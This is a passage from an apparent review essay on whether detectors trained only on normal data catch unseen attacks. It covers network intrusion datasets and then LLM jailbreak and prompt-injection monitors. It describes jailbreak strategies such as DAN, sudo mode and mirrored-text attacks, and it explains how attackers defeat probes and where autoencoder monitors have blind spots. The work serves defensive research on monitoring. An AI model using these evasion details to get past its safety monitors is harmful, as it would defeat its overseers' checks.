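Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022) report in *Network Intrusion Detection* that their corrected dataset contains 11 Heartbleed flows, 12 SQL injection flows and about 1.4 million benign flows. Wilkie and colleagues therefore compared detectors on about 23 examples of unseen attacks.

There are only 11 Heartbleed flows, so each accounts for about 0.09 of that class's AUROC. Reaching 95% recall means catching all 11, so the false-positive rate at that recall depends entirely on the flow the detector scores as least suspicious. Even if the flows were independent samples of Heartbleed attacks, a detector that caught all 11 could still miss up to 24% of such attacks in general, at the 95% confidence level.

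The test has about a dozen samples each of two new attacks, Heartbleed and SQL injection, but the samples of each aren't independent because they are in effect pieces of one attack. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity lists a single 20-minute Heartbleed session between one attacker and one victim, and the SQL injection lasted two minutes.

Wilkie and colleagues find that CLAD's lead over the other methods is statistically significant, but their test compares 20 training runs on the same 23 flows. The lead would probably recur if they trained the networks again, but the test is little evidence that it would hold for a different new attack.

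A classifier that detected known attacks almost perfectly ranked a new attack, on average over 20 runs, as less suspicious than nearly all normal traffic. Detecting known attacks well therefore doesn't guarantee detecting new ones. The CLAD result shows that training on labelled attacks doesn't always cause this failure. Two attacks are too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

### Detection with false alarms capped at 1%

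Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, excluded Heartbleed from a similar experiment because its 11 flows were too few. Using another corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, Zaro held out six larger attack families, one at a time, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign validation traffic.

Four of the detectors were supervised. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random parts of the data, and another was XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. The other two were neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer. The benign-only detectors were an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a flow as abnormal if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest.

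The table shows the share of each unseen family that the detectors caught, averaged over five runs. Denial-of-service attacks overload a server, and distributed ones do so from many machines.

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
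| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

All four supervised detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families in their training data, so on unseen families the random forest lost about 24 percentage points and the transformer about 77. The autoencoder lost nothing because it trains on no attacks, but it caught only 4.6% of those from unseen families. Choosing the detector with the smallest drop would therefore mean choosing one of the two that caught the fewest new attacks.

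The autoencoder's mean AUROC in this experiment was 0.90. Its results on distributed denial of service show how a high AUROC can accompany poor detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUROC on that family was 0.959, so an attack flow looked more abnormal than 95.9% of benign flows on average. To be caught at a 1% false-positive rate, it would have to look more abnormal than 99% of them. Zaro points out that benign traffic has a long tail of odd but harmless flows, which use up all the allowed false alarms before the threshold is low enough to flag the attacks.

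Supervised detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them. This is a reason to be cautious about the AUROCs that Rasyidi and colleagues and Wilkie and colleagues report, since a difference of a few hundredths can correspond to a large practical difference or to none.

Some of the supervised detectors' advantage comes from distributed denial of service, which every classifier recognised. Zaro suggests they did so because ordinary denial of service, which looks similar, was still in the training data. With distributed denial of service excluded, the convolutional network's mean falls to 11.0% and the transformer's to 7.4%, while the isolation forest's rises to 12.6%. The neural classifiers then have no clear lead over benign-only detection, but the random forest still averages 71.4% and XGBoost 28.2%. The type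 of model mattered at least as much here as whether it trained on attacks.

Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in random data sampling and the models' starting state. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. Zaro draws no conclusions about botnets and web attacks individually, because the tests included only 221 botnet flows and 32 web attack flows.

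Zaro also tried a method meant for unfamiliar inputs. Zaro trained the random forest and XGBoost to identify the attack family, and the system flagged a flow if the model matched it to a known family or wasn't confident that it was benign. This raised XGBoost's mean from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

### A broader comparison that favours detectors without labels

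In the widest comparison, however, methods that learned without labels caught more unknown attacks than supervised ones. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, trained 47 algorithms on 11 datasets and on 58 variants of them, each with one attack category removed. On average, no supervised method caught more than 40% of the unknown attacks, while every method that learned without labels caught at least 50%.

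XGBoost, the supervised method with the best overall performance, caught 38% of unknown attacks. The best method without labels, a boosted version of FastABOD, caught 65%. FastABOD measures the angles between lines drawn from a data point to pairs of its neighbours. The angles vary widely for a point inside a cluster, because its neighbours lie in all directions. They vary little for an outlier, because its neighbours all lie in a similar direction. Boosting combines many copies of the detector, each trained with different weights on the data.

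In this comparison, the methods without labels detected more unknown attacks, and their performance fell less. The finding draws on 11 datasets, so it deserves more weight than any single result on CIC-IDS2017. But it doesn't quite apply to benign-only detectors, because the methods without labels learned from data that still contained the other attacks, unmarked. Zoppi and colleagues also chose each method's settings by how well it classified labelled data, and they didn't test an autoencoder.

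Zoppi and colleagues also didn't hold the false-positive rate fixed, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Zaro. XGBoost caught similar shares of unseen attacks in the two studies, 38% and 40%, but detectors trained without labels caught at least half in Zoppi's study and about a tenth or less in Zaro's. A detector can always catch more attacks by raising more alarms, and the measures that Zoppi and colleagues report don't show how far the 65% would fall if the false-positive rate were capped at 1%.

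Overall, XGBoost classified 94.8% of the data correctly and boosted FastABOD 90.8%. Zoppi and colleagues find that FastABOD tends to be more accurate than XGBoost when unknown attacks exceed 10% of the test data. Wilkie and colleagues observe that attacks of all kinds may make up less than 1% of traffic. Few real networks would therefore reach the 10% threshold. An operator might still prefer FastABOD if a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

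### Laboratory traffic

These studies are not fully independent, because Rasyidi and colleagues, Wilkie and colleagues and Zaro all used versions of the same five-day recording, which is also one of the 11 datasets in the broader comparison. Rosay and colleagues describe the recorded network as having four attacking machines and ten victims. Software agents that imitate human users produced the benign traffic. *NetFlow Datasets for ML-Based NIDS* explains that such recordings are common because labelled traffic from real networks is hard to get.

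In a network this small, an attack type is often one tool run by one machine against one target for a few minutes. Holding it out tests whether a detector can recognise that particular episode, and another tool for the same kind of attack might produce quite different traffic. Simulated users are also likely to be more regular than real ones, which makes normal traffic easier to model. If anything, this should make benign-only detectors look better than they would on a real network, so the autoencoder's 4.6% in Zaro's experiment is more striking.

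Errors in the original dataset could make benign-only detectors less accurate. Rosay and colleagues found 34 wrongly calculated features and many flows labelled benign that look like port scans. An autoencoder trained on those flows would tend to miss port scans. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* concludes that mistakes in this dataset and its successor cast doubt on the findings of many publications.

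Corrections to CIC-IDS2017 can change results substantially. When Rosay and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, the false-positive rate of one simple classifier fell from 22.1% to 6.4%. Rasyidi and colleagues appear to have used the original release, on which their two scores were nearly tied at 0.850 and 0.846, so either score could easily have been the higher one on corrected data.

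## What language-model experiments show about unseen jailbreaks

In the network experiments, supervised detectors often lost more accuracy than benign-only ones when researchers withheld an attack type, but some supervised detectors still caught more of the withheld attacks. It is harder to say whether the same holds for jailbreaks. Some researchers have measured how much worse supervised monitors do on unfamiliar data, and others have measured how well detectors trained without jailbreaks catch them, but hardly anyone has done both in one experiment.

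### How much a probe loses on an unfamiliar dataset

Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* provides the clearest measurements of how much worse supervised classifiers do on new kinds of attack. Fomin trained linear probes, which score a prompt by a weighted sum of a language model's activations, on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email.

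The table compares the probes' AUROCs in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, with those on datasets held out from training.

| Monitored model | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the losses at between 8.0 and 16.5 points. An AUROC of 0.912 is still far better than chance, but detections are few at a strict threshold. The Llama probe caught 55.6% of the prompts in unfamiliar jailbreak datasets when its threshold was set to flag 3% of benign prompts, and 20.4% when it was set to flag 0.4%.

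The averages also combine very different results. At its default threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the injection arrives in the output of a software tool, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. An operator could not have predicted either result from the cross-validation scores, which were nearly perfect for every model.

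New kinds of attack explain only part of the loss. Five of the datasets contain only benign text, so leaving them out of training tests the probe on unfamiliar benign text. The Llama probe flagged 17.4% of the emails from the energy company Enron when it had not trained on that collection, but only 0.8% of a separate sample of them when it had.

Fomin's calculation of the AUROC may also exaggerate the loss. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the calculation ranks all the scores together. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank their own prompts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. This problem doesn't arise within a single dataset, and the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 within the six datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

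### Dataset shortcuts

Dataset shortcuts are a likely reason for the loss. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. Any feature that identifies one of these eleven datasets also reveals the prompt's label. Fomin showed that such features are easy to find by training another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

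That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a bottleneck, but a sparse one expands it. It turns a few thousand activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and each of the others ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Fomin used these features to measure how far a probe depends on a single dataset. If w is a feature's weight in the full probe and w(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out, then

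retention = the smallest value of w(−i)/w over all datasets i.

For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.03. One real feature had a retention that low. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 22 did on Gemma. These counts depend on the chosen cut-off. For Llama, the count would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

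Fomin tried seven remedies, but the largest improvement in average accuracy was 0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. The remedies included balancing the datasets, giving some prompts more weight, and training the probe against a second network that tried to guess each prompt's dataset. Another was deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent and by 1.75 points overall. Deleting random directions made almost no difference. Some of the same directions evidently encode both a prompt's source and its harmfulness, so removing information about one damages information about the other.

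This doesn't prove that shortcuts cause the loss, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. What counts as malicious also differs between datasets. One consists of attempts to obtain a password, and another includes prompts with a political bias. A probe trained on the other datasets may never have learned to classify such prompts as malicious, and if so, repairing its features wouldn't help.

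Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested more directly whether probes respond to the source of a text. They trained one probe on an early layer of the language model Vicuna-7B and another on a middle layer. They then measured how well each probe could tell apart two collections of harmless text. A perfect harm detector should do no better than chance on this task.

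| Measure | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts from one benchmark | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 89% | 21% |
| Harmless prompts from the same benchmark blocked | 26% | 7% |
| Harmful prompts blocked after an attacker had rewritten them | 0% | 0% |

The early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe did detect harm, but it also responded to which collection a prompt came from. Its threshold was meant to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, yet it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. Neither probe stopped an attacker who knew about it and kept recombining introductory sentences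 until the prompt passed.

Training on benign data alone would not remove this corpus effect, which could also explain some of Trust The Typical's results.

### Withholding one kind of jailbreak

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) ran a test much closer to the ones in network security. They sorted about 1,500 jailbreaks by strategy and withheld one type at a time from the training data of a supervised classifier, a fine-tuned version of the 110-million-parameter language model BERT. When the data was split at random, so that every type could appear in training, the classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.997.

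| Withheld type | What the prompt does | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Gives the model a part to play | 0.99 | 96% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 1.00 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to unlock an unrestricted mode | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to imitate a jailbroken one | 0.99 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives moral reasons for breaking the rules | 0.99 | 92% |

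The classifier lost very little recall on jailbreak types withheld from its training. It did worst on ethical appeals, which Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct strategy in their data, where recall fell by about six points. The superior-model, sudo-mode and simulated-jailbreak types all belong to one broader family, so when the researchers withheld one of them, the classifier still trained on the other two.

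A truly new jailbreak would probably be harder to catch, for two reasons. Most of the type labels came from other classifiers, which were right only a little over 80% of the time, so some examples of each withheld type probably stayed in the training data under another label. Also, about 95% of the jailbreaks came from a single collection, which also supplied the ordinary prompts for training. Jailbreaks in the data share a vocabulary, including "OpenAI", "ethical" and "DAN" (short for "do anything now", a well-known jailbreak persona). The classifier may have learned to recognise this style of writing, which new strategies from the same collection would also have.

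Fomin's results were much less reassuring when a whole category was left out of training. The Llama probe caught 71.1% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when only one dataset was left out at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out together. For the two datasets devoted to jailbreaks, the share fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. This small drop is weak evidence about new types of attack, because some of the mixed datasets still in training also contain jailbreaks.

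Supervised monitors can evidently lose almost no performance or fail on most of a new dataset. The result seems to depend more on how closely the withheld examples resemble the training examples than on whether they are labeled as a separate category.

### An autoencoder that rebuilds safety scores

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Shuang Liang and colleagues, is the closest counterpart to the network experiments with autoencoders. Their detector protects models that accept both images and text. Its training data contain no jailbreaks, so every attack in the test is new to it.

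Liang and colleagues train one linear classifier for each layer of the model, using 100 pairs of safe and harmful queries, to estimate from that layer's activations how likely a query is to be unsafe. They keep the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on validation data, which gives a short list of probabilities for every input. They then use 320 safe inputs to train the autoencoder to rebuild these lists, rather than the user's input or the model's raw activations. Its reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

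A safe input might score about 0.1 in each of three layers, while a jailbreak might score 0.8 and 0.6 in the first two but only 0.2 in the last, because it has nearly succeeded in making the request look harmless. If the autoencoder rebuilds the jailbreak's scores as (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), the error is 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.53, far higher than for a safe input. A monitor that used only the last layer's score would probably miss the attack. On average, real attacks scored between safe inputs and openly harmful ones, and Liang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks leave traces in the intermediate layers.

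They tested the detector with six attack methods on three models. FC-Attack puts the request in a flowchart, JOOD transforms inputs into unfamiliar forms, and HADES combines constructed images with small changes to their pixels. VAJM and UMK also alter pixels, and UMK adds optimised text. MML hides the request in mirrored writing and a scrambled list of words, which the model has to put back together. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

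| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 0.990 (48%) | 1.000 (100%) | 0.990 (71%) |
| JOOD | 0.967 (44%) | 0.989 (82%) | 0.968 (77%) |
| HADES | 0.999 (98%) | 0.999 (98%) | 0.998 (100%) |
| MML | 0.965 (0%) | 0.925 (0%) | 0.880 (0%) |
| VAJM | 0.996 (80%) | 1.000 (100%) | 0.994 (94%) |
| UMK | 0.976 (22%) | 0.989 (79%) | 0.992 (90%) |
| Average | 0.982 (49%) | 0.984 (76%) | 0.971 (72%) |

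These averages are impressive for attacks the detector has never seen, and they held up when Liang and colleagues repeated the test with several times as many examples of most attacks. The safe test inputs also came from a different dataset than the safe training inputs, which makes this test harder than most tests of Trust The Typical.

The MML results show the same gap that Zaro found in network traffic between AUROC and detection at a strict threshold. With a looser threshold, set to flag about 10% of safe inputs, the detector caught at least 91% of the MML attacks on LLaVA. One harmless request for code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an MML attack.

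### What the labelled queries contribute

By the definitions used here, Liang and colleagues' method is a supervised classifier followed by a benign-only detector. The layer classifiers learn to recognise harmful requests from labelled AdvBench queries, but no part of the method is trained on jailbreaks, which disguise such requests. They describe the method as free of attack data because they count only jailbreaks as attacks.

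Much of the method's performance depends on its supervised part. When Liang and colleagues removed the layer classifiers and gave the autoencoder raw activations, performance fell further than in any of their other ablations. Replacing the safety scores with features from HiddenDetect, which detects signs of refusal in a model's activations, recovered some of the loss, but the AUROC was only 0.811, compared with 0.982 for the full method.

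The autoencoder also helped. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that flagged an input if any layer's score exceeded that layer's threshold, the AUROC dropped to between 0.857 and 0.875. But this rule is a weak alternative because one unusual layer is enough to trigger an alarm. Comparing the autoencoder with an average of the scores, or with an ordinary classifier trained on all of them, would better show how much the benign-only step adds.

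The choice of harmful queries mattered less. With queries from HarmBench instead of AdvBench, the average AUROC was between 0.984 and 0.985 on all three models, and the result for MML on CogVLM rose from 0.880 to 0.960.

Penalising the autoencoder for rebuilding harmful queries well raised the AUROC for MML on every model, to 0.991 on CogVLM, but lowered it for JOOD on every model, from 0.968 to 0.901 on CogVLM. Ye and colleagues found a similar trade-off with clothing images.

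None of the five rival methods in the main comparison was trained on jailbreaks. GradSafe, which examines the gradients a prompt produces, was the strongest of them on Qwen2.5-VL, with an average AUROC of 0.941. On the other two models, HiddenDetect came second with about 0.83. The experiment shows that this detector beats other methods that need no jailbreak data, but not whether a classifier trained on five of the attacks would have caught the sixth.

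### Making harmful examples from harmless ones

Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, go a step further and use no real harmful inputs in training. They start with harmless pairs of an image and a text, and alter them in three ways:

- **Mismatch:** they pair the image with another text, replace a key object in the text, or cover part of the image.
- **Harmful content:** they insert a harmful concept into both the text and the image.
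- **Manipulative format:** they add a template of the kind that jailbreaks use to disguise a request.

The detector has one component for each alteration and adds up the components' scores. The component for harmful content compares each input with a stored list of harmful concepts, and an autoencoder then reconstructs the pattern of matches. As in Liang and colleagues' work, the autoencoder processes a measure of harm rather than the input directly.

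SelfGuard's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 on three collections of multimodal jailbreaks. The best earlier method, JailDAM, which also learns from benign data and a list of harmful concepts, scored between 0.947 and 0.961. Combining SelfGuard's three components helped, since none of them scored above 0.916 alone on any of the collections.

SelfGuard trains on harmless data, so people don't have to collect attacks, but they still have to describe them. Its list of concepts comes from a written safety policy, much as the training data for Constitutional Classifiers come from written rules. The component for harmful content, used by itself, had an AUROC of 0.736 with only one of its 13 categories of harm and 0.914 with all 13. The format component also depends on someone's idea of how jailbreaks are worded.

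Jing and colleagues also tested their detector on five sets of attacks from newer benchmarks, where the AUROC stayed between 0.963 and 0.986. It fell to 0.854 on a benchmark where the image and the text are harmless separately but harmful together. To test a shift in the harmless data, they trained the detector on harmless pairs from one dataset and tested it on harmless pairs from another. The AUROC was 0.972 in one direction and 0.940 in the other, so the high scores don't depend on training and test data having the same source.

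Another test addresses the dataset shortcut more directly. Some jailbreaks present the harmful request as a picture of text, which looks unlike an ordinary photograph. Jing and colleagues turned harmless questions into similar pictures and varied the fonts, colours and sizes in both the harmful and harmless groups. SelfGuard still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998, while JailDAM's AUROC fell to 0.545. This is good evidence that SelfGuard doesn't just detect pictures of text. But every harmless picture came with the instruction to answer the question in the image. If the attacks came with a different instruction, SelfGuard could have used that difference to separate the groups.

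False alarms remain a serious problem. SelfGuard caught 99.1% of attacks but also flagged 20.2% of harmless prompts that were unusually long, complex or formulaic. JailDAM flagged 34.9% of the same harmless prompts, and two models fine-tuned on labelled harmful data flagged about 40%.

### Both kinds of detector on the same model

No published experiment appears to have trained a supervised detector and a benign-only detector on the same language-model features and tested both on attacks withheld from the supervised one. The comparison is therefore indirect.

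The closest attempt, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), compares benign-only detectors with a supervised linear probe on the activations of six language models. The simplest detector passes the activations of safe inputs through a sparse autoencoder and clusters the results. It scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, counting only the features most often active in safe inputs. A second version gives each cluster its own slightly adjusted autoencoder and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

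The supervised probe's AUROC was between 0.972 and 0.993. The two benign-only methods scored between 0.856 and 0.937 on the five larger models and below 0.8 on the smallest. Chen and colleagues include the probe only as a reference and do not rank it. Fomin's probes also scored above 0.99 on familiar data, but lower on an unfamiliar dataset.

Chen and colleagues' best benign-only result on Llama-3-8B was 0.937, and Fomin's supervised probe on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The two studies used different datasets, and Fomin's test included unfamiliar benign text, so a shared test could easily reverse the 0.025 difference. If the scores were comparable, they would mean that the supervised probe loses its lead on unfamiliar data and performs about as well as the benign-only detector.

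Chen and colleagues also found that methods which compress all safe activations into one small representation, as a standard autoencoder does, performed much worse than their own. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' poor result with raw activations. Adding a small labelled set, at most about 1% of the data, brought Chen and colleagues' methods close to the best possible performance. Unsafe inputs tended to fall into a few of the safe clusters, so a few labels were enough to show where the detector should be stricter. Like the experiments with labelled web attacks, this result favours using some labels to refine a model of normal use.

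Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, compare the two kinds of detector on the same jailbreaks. Their method needs only 200 harmless examples. It measures how much the model's internal state changes from each layer to the next, and flags a prompt if the pattern is unusual. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless prompts, it caught 92% to 100% of DAN jailbreaks on four models, and 62% to 100% of milder role-play prompts.

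A supervised detector called LLMScan was almost perfect on three of the four models. Its average AUROC was higher than that of Min and colleagues' detector by 0.16 on Llama-3-8B and by 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. However, LLMScan was trained on labelled examples of each attack, so this comparison shows only how the two detectors perform when the kinds of attack are already known.

Fomin's study comes close to making the missing comparison between benign-only detectors and supervised classifiers. Besides the linear probe, it tested a method that stores the average activations of benign and malicious prompts and classifies a new prompt by its distance from each. On the held-out datasets, this method was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It flagged only 7.3% of the unfamiliar Enron emails, less than half as many as the probe, and caught slightly more of the attacks in AdvBench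 and InjecAgent. But it caught only 34% of the injections in LLMail, compared with 71% for the probe. The method isn't benign-only, because it also uses an average of known attacks. Repeating the test with only the benign average would have compared the two approaches on the same activations and held-out data.

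## Ordinary-looking attacks and unfamiliar legitimate use

A benign-only detector measures how unusual an input is, and its operators assume that the unusual inputs are the harmful ones. When that assumption fails, the detector misses attacks that look normal or flags legitimate users who are doing something nobody has done before. Tests on held-out attacks can reveal the misses but provide little information about false alarms caused by new legitimate uses.

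### Why an autoencoder can rebuild an anomaly

The autoencoder in the earlier two-number example kept only the average of each pair, so it missed the attack (9, 9). It would also miss (50, 50). If all the normal numbers lie between 0 and 5, 50 is at least ten times as large as any number in the training data, but the pair's error is still 0. The harmless pair (3, 2) has an error of 0.5, and almost every pair in the training data also has an error above 0.

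Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every well-trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. Suppose the data are centred on zero and the bottleneck holds k numbers. Training then finds the k perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. If V is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the rebuilt copy of an input x is xVVᵀ. Now take any input of the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of k numbers. Its rebuilt copy is

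aVVᵀ = c(VᵀV)Vᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. Inputs of this form make up a flat surface without edges, which in the two-number example is the diagonal line. An input can move outward along that surface until it is as far from the normal data as anyone likes, and its error stays at 0.

Autoencoders in real use are nonlinear. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for a negative number and leave a positive number unchanged. This helps the detector catch only some extreme inputs. Suppose the encoder adds the two numbers and passes the sum through a ReLU unit, and the decoder outputs half of the result twice. The pair (50, 50) gives a sum of 100, which passes through unchanged, so the error is still 0 and the detector misses the pair. The pair (−50, −50) gives −100, which the unit turns into 0. The rebuilt copy is (0, 0), so the error is 5,000 and the detector catches the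 pair.

Bouman and Heskes expect something similar in larger networks beyond the edge of the training data, because no more units switch on or off there and the network behaves like a linear one. They trained small autoencoders on artificial points on a plane and found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the area where the normal points lay. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided this. But when the normal points formed two clusters, a sigmoid network reconstructed points between the clusters better than many of the normal points. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train.

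The most striking failure came from an autoencoder that Bouman and Heskes trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a bottleneck of two numbers. They searched for pairs of bottleneck values that lay away from those of real digits but still gave a low reconstruction error, and decoded one pair into an image. The image resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47, so any threshold that flagged it would also flag every real digit in the data.

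The researchers constructed that image by searching for a failure, so it shows that such inputs exist, but not that attacks often resemble them. The failure also depended on the choice of digits and on the network's random starting state, and it sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. An operator with only normal data for testing has no good way to know whether a particular autoencoder will fail on future attacks. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for badly placed areas of low error after training. An attacker with a copy of the detector could run the same search, although an attacker on a language model would also have to find a text that produces numbers in one of those areas, and such a text may not exist.

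Also checking the bottleneck values would catch (50, 50), because an average of 50 is far outside the normal range. This check would be less reliable for anomalies that lie between groups of normal data. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the digits 0 and 1 and found a blend of the two that it reconstructed with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a real digit was 1.61. The blend's bottleneck values lay where those of the two digits meet.

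### Models that find the wrong images likely

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on the widespread belief that it is safer to estimate the density of normal data directly, without reconstruction. They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers.

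The model rated the house numbers as more likely than the kind of photograph it had trained on. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where a lower value means a more likely image. That is a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 numbers in each image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for clothing. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same error, including the variational autoencoder, a relative of the ordinary autoencoder. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely.

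For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the effect by how much each dataset varies. House-number images vary less, so they fall near the middle of the range that the photographs cover. In the 1,024-dimensional bell-shaped distribution described earlier, the density at the centre is e^512 times higher than in the thin shell that contains nearly every sample. Even a detector with a perfect density estimate would therefore score the centre as the most normal input possible.

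These were image models from 2018, so the figures don't carry over to monitors for language models. The lesson did carry over, and Ganguly and colleagues cite this failure to explain why Trust The Typical measures typicality instead of density.

### Harmful requests in ordinary language

An attacker doesn't need a mathematical trick if a plainly worded harmful request scores as normal. Besides their own detector, Ganguly and colleagues tested nine older methods that learned only from safe prompts and scored each prompt by its embedding. Four of the nine did worse than chance on all six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks. One of the four, ViM, had an AUROC of 0.157 on XSTest, a collection of short, plainly worded questions, which means it rated a random harmful question as more normal than a random safe prompt about 84% of the time.

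Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers, so adapting them to text may explain some of the failure. But the results also depended heavily on the kind of harm tested. A method called FDBD scored an AUROC of 0.802 on XSTest, compared with 0.679 for Trust The Typical, but on harmful prompts about coding FDBD scored 0.294 and Trust The Typical scored above 0.99. An operator who doesn't know what the next attack will look like has no basis for choosing between the two methods.

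Several of the same methods were close to perfect at a different task, in which the "safe" data consisted of mathematics problems and the rest was about philosophy, literature or cooking. Nearly every method told the two apart. Sentence embeddings evidently represent a text's topic very well, which is useful to a company whose mathematics tutor should not discuss anything else. It is much less useful for detecting misuse, because a recipe is unusual for a mathematics tutor but harmless, while a question about making a nerve agent may resemble the ordinary questions that a chemistry assistant receives.

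To detect plainly worded harm, a monitor needs to represent harmful prompts differently from harmless ones. Ganguly and colleagues tried to achieve this by having a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, write a short safety analysis of each prompt, then embedding the analysis followed by the prompt as one text. The table shows how this changed the AUROC of Trust The Typical.

| Test | Version of the detector | Prompt alone | With safety analysis |
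|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, borderline requests | One-class support vector machine | 0.934 | 0.858 |
| OR-Bench, borderline requests | Gaussian mixture | 0.911 | 0.859 |
| Toxic prompts in English | Gaussian mixture | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Toxic prompts in German | Gaussian mixture | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| Toxic prompts in Spanish | Gaussian mixture | 0.952 | 0.982 |

The analysis improved results in German and Spanish but made them worse in English and on the borderline requests, where it should have been most useful. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that the explicit safety labels made harmless borderline prompts look more like harmful ones. A judge's opinion can also be wrong, and part of it may be lost when it passes through an embedding and a model of normal use.

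The jailbreak detector of Liang and colleagues succeeded with a similar idea, but its safety scores come from classifiers trained on labelled harmful requests. However much normal data a monitor trains on, it can't learn from that data alone that an ordinary sentence asks for something dangerous. It also needs knowledge of what harm is, which can come from labelled requests, a written policy or the safety training of the monitored model. Once the monitor's representation includes that knowledge, its benign-only part can detect unusual patterns of apparent harm.

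Reading the model's answer helps a supervised classifier but may not help a benign-only detector, because detailed instructions for a dangerous synthesis can read much like those for a harmless one.

### Attacks split into innocent parts

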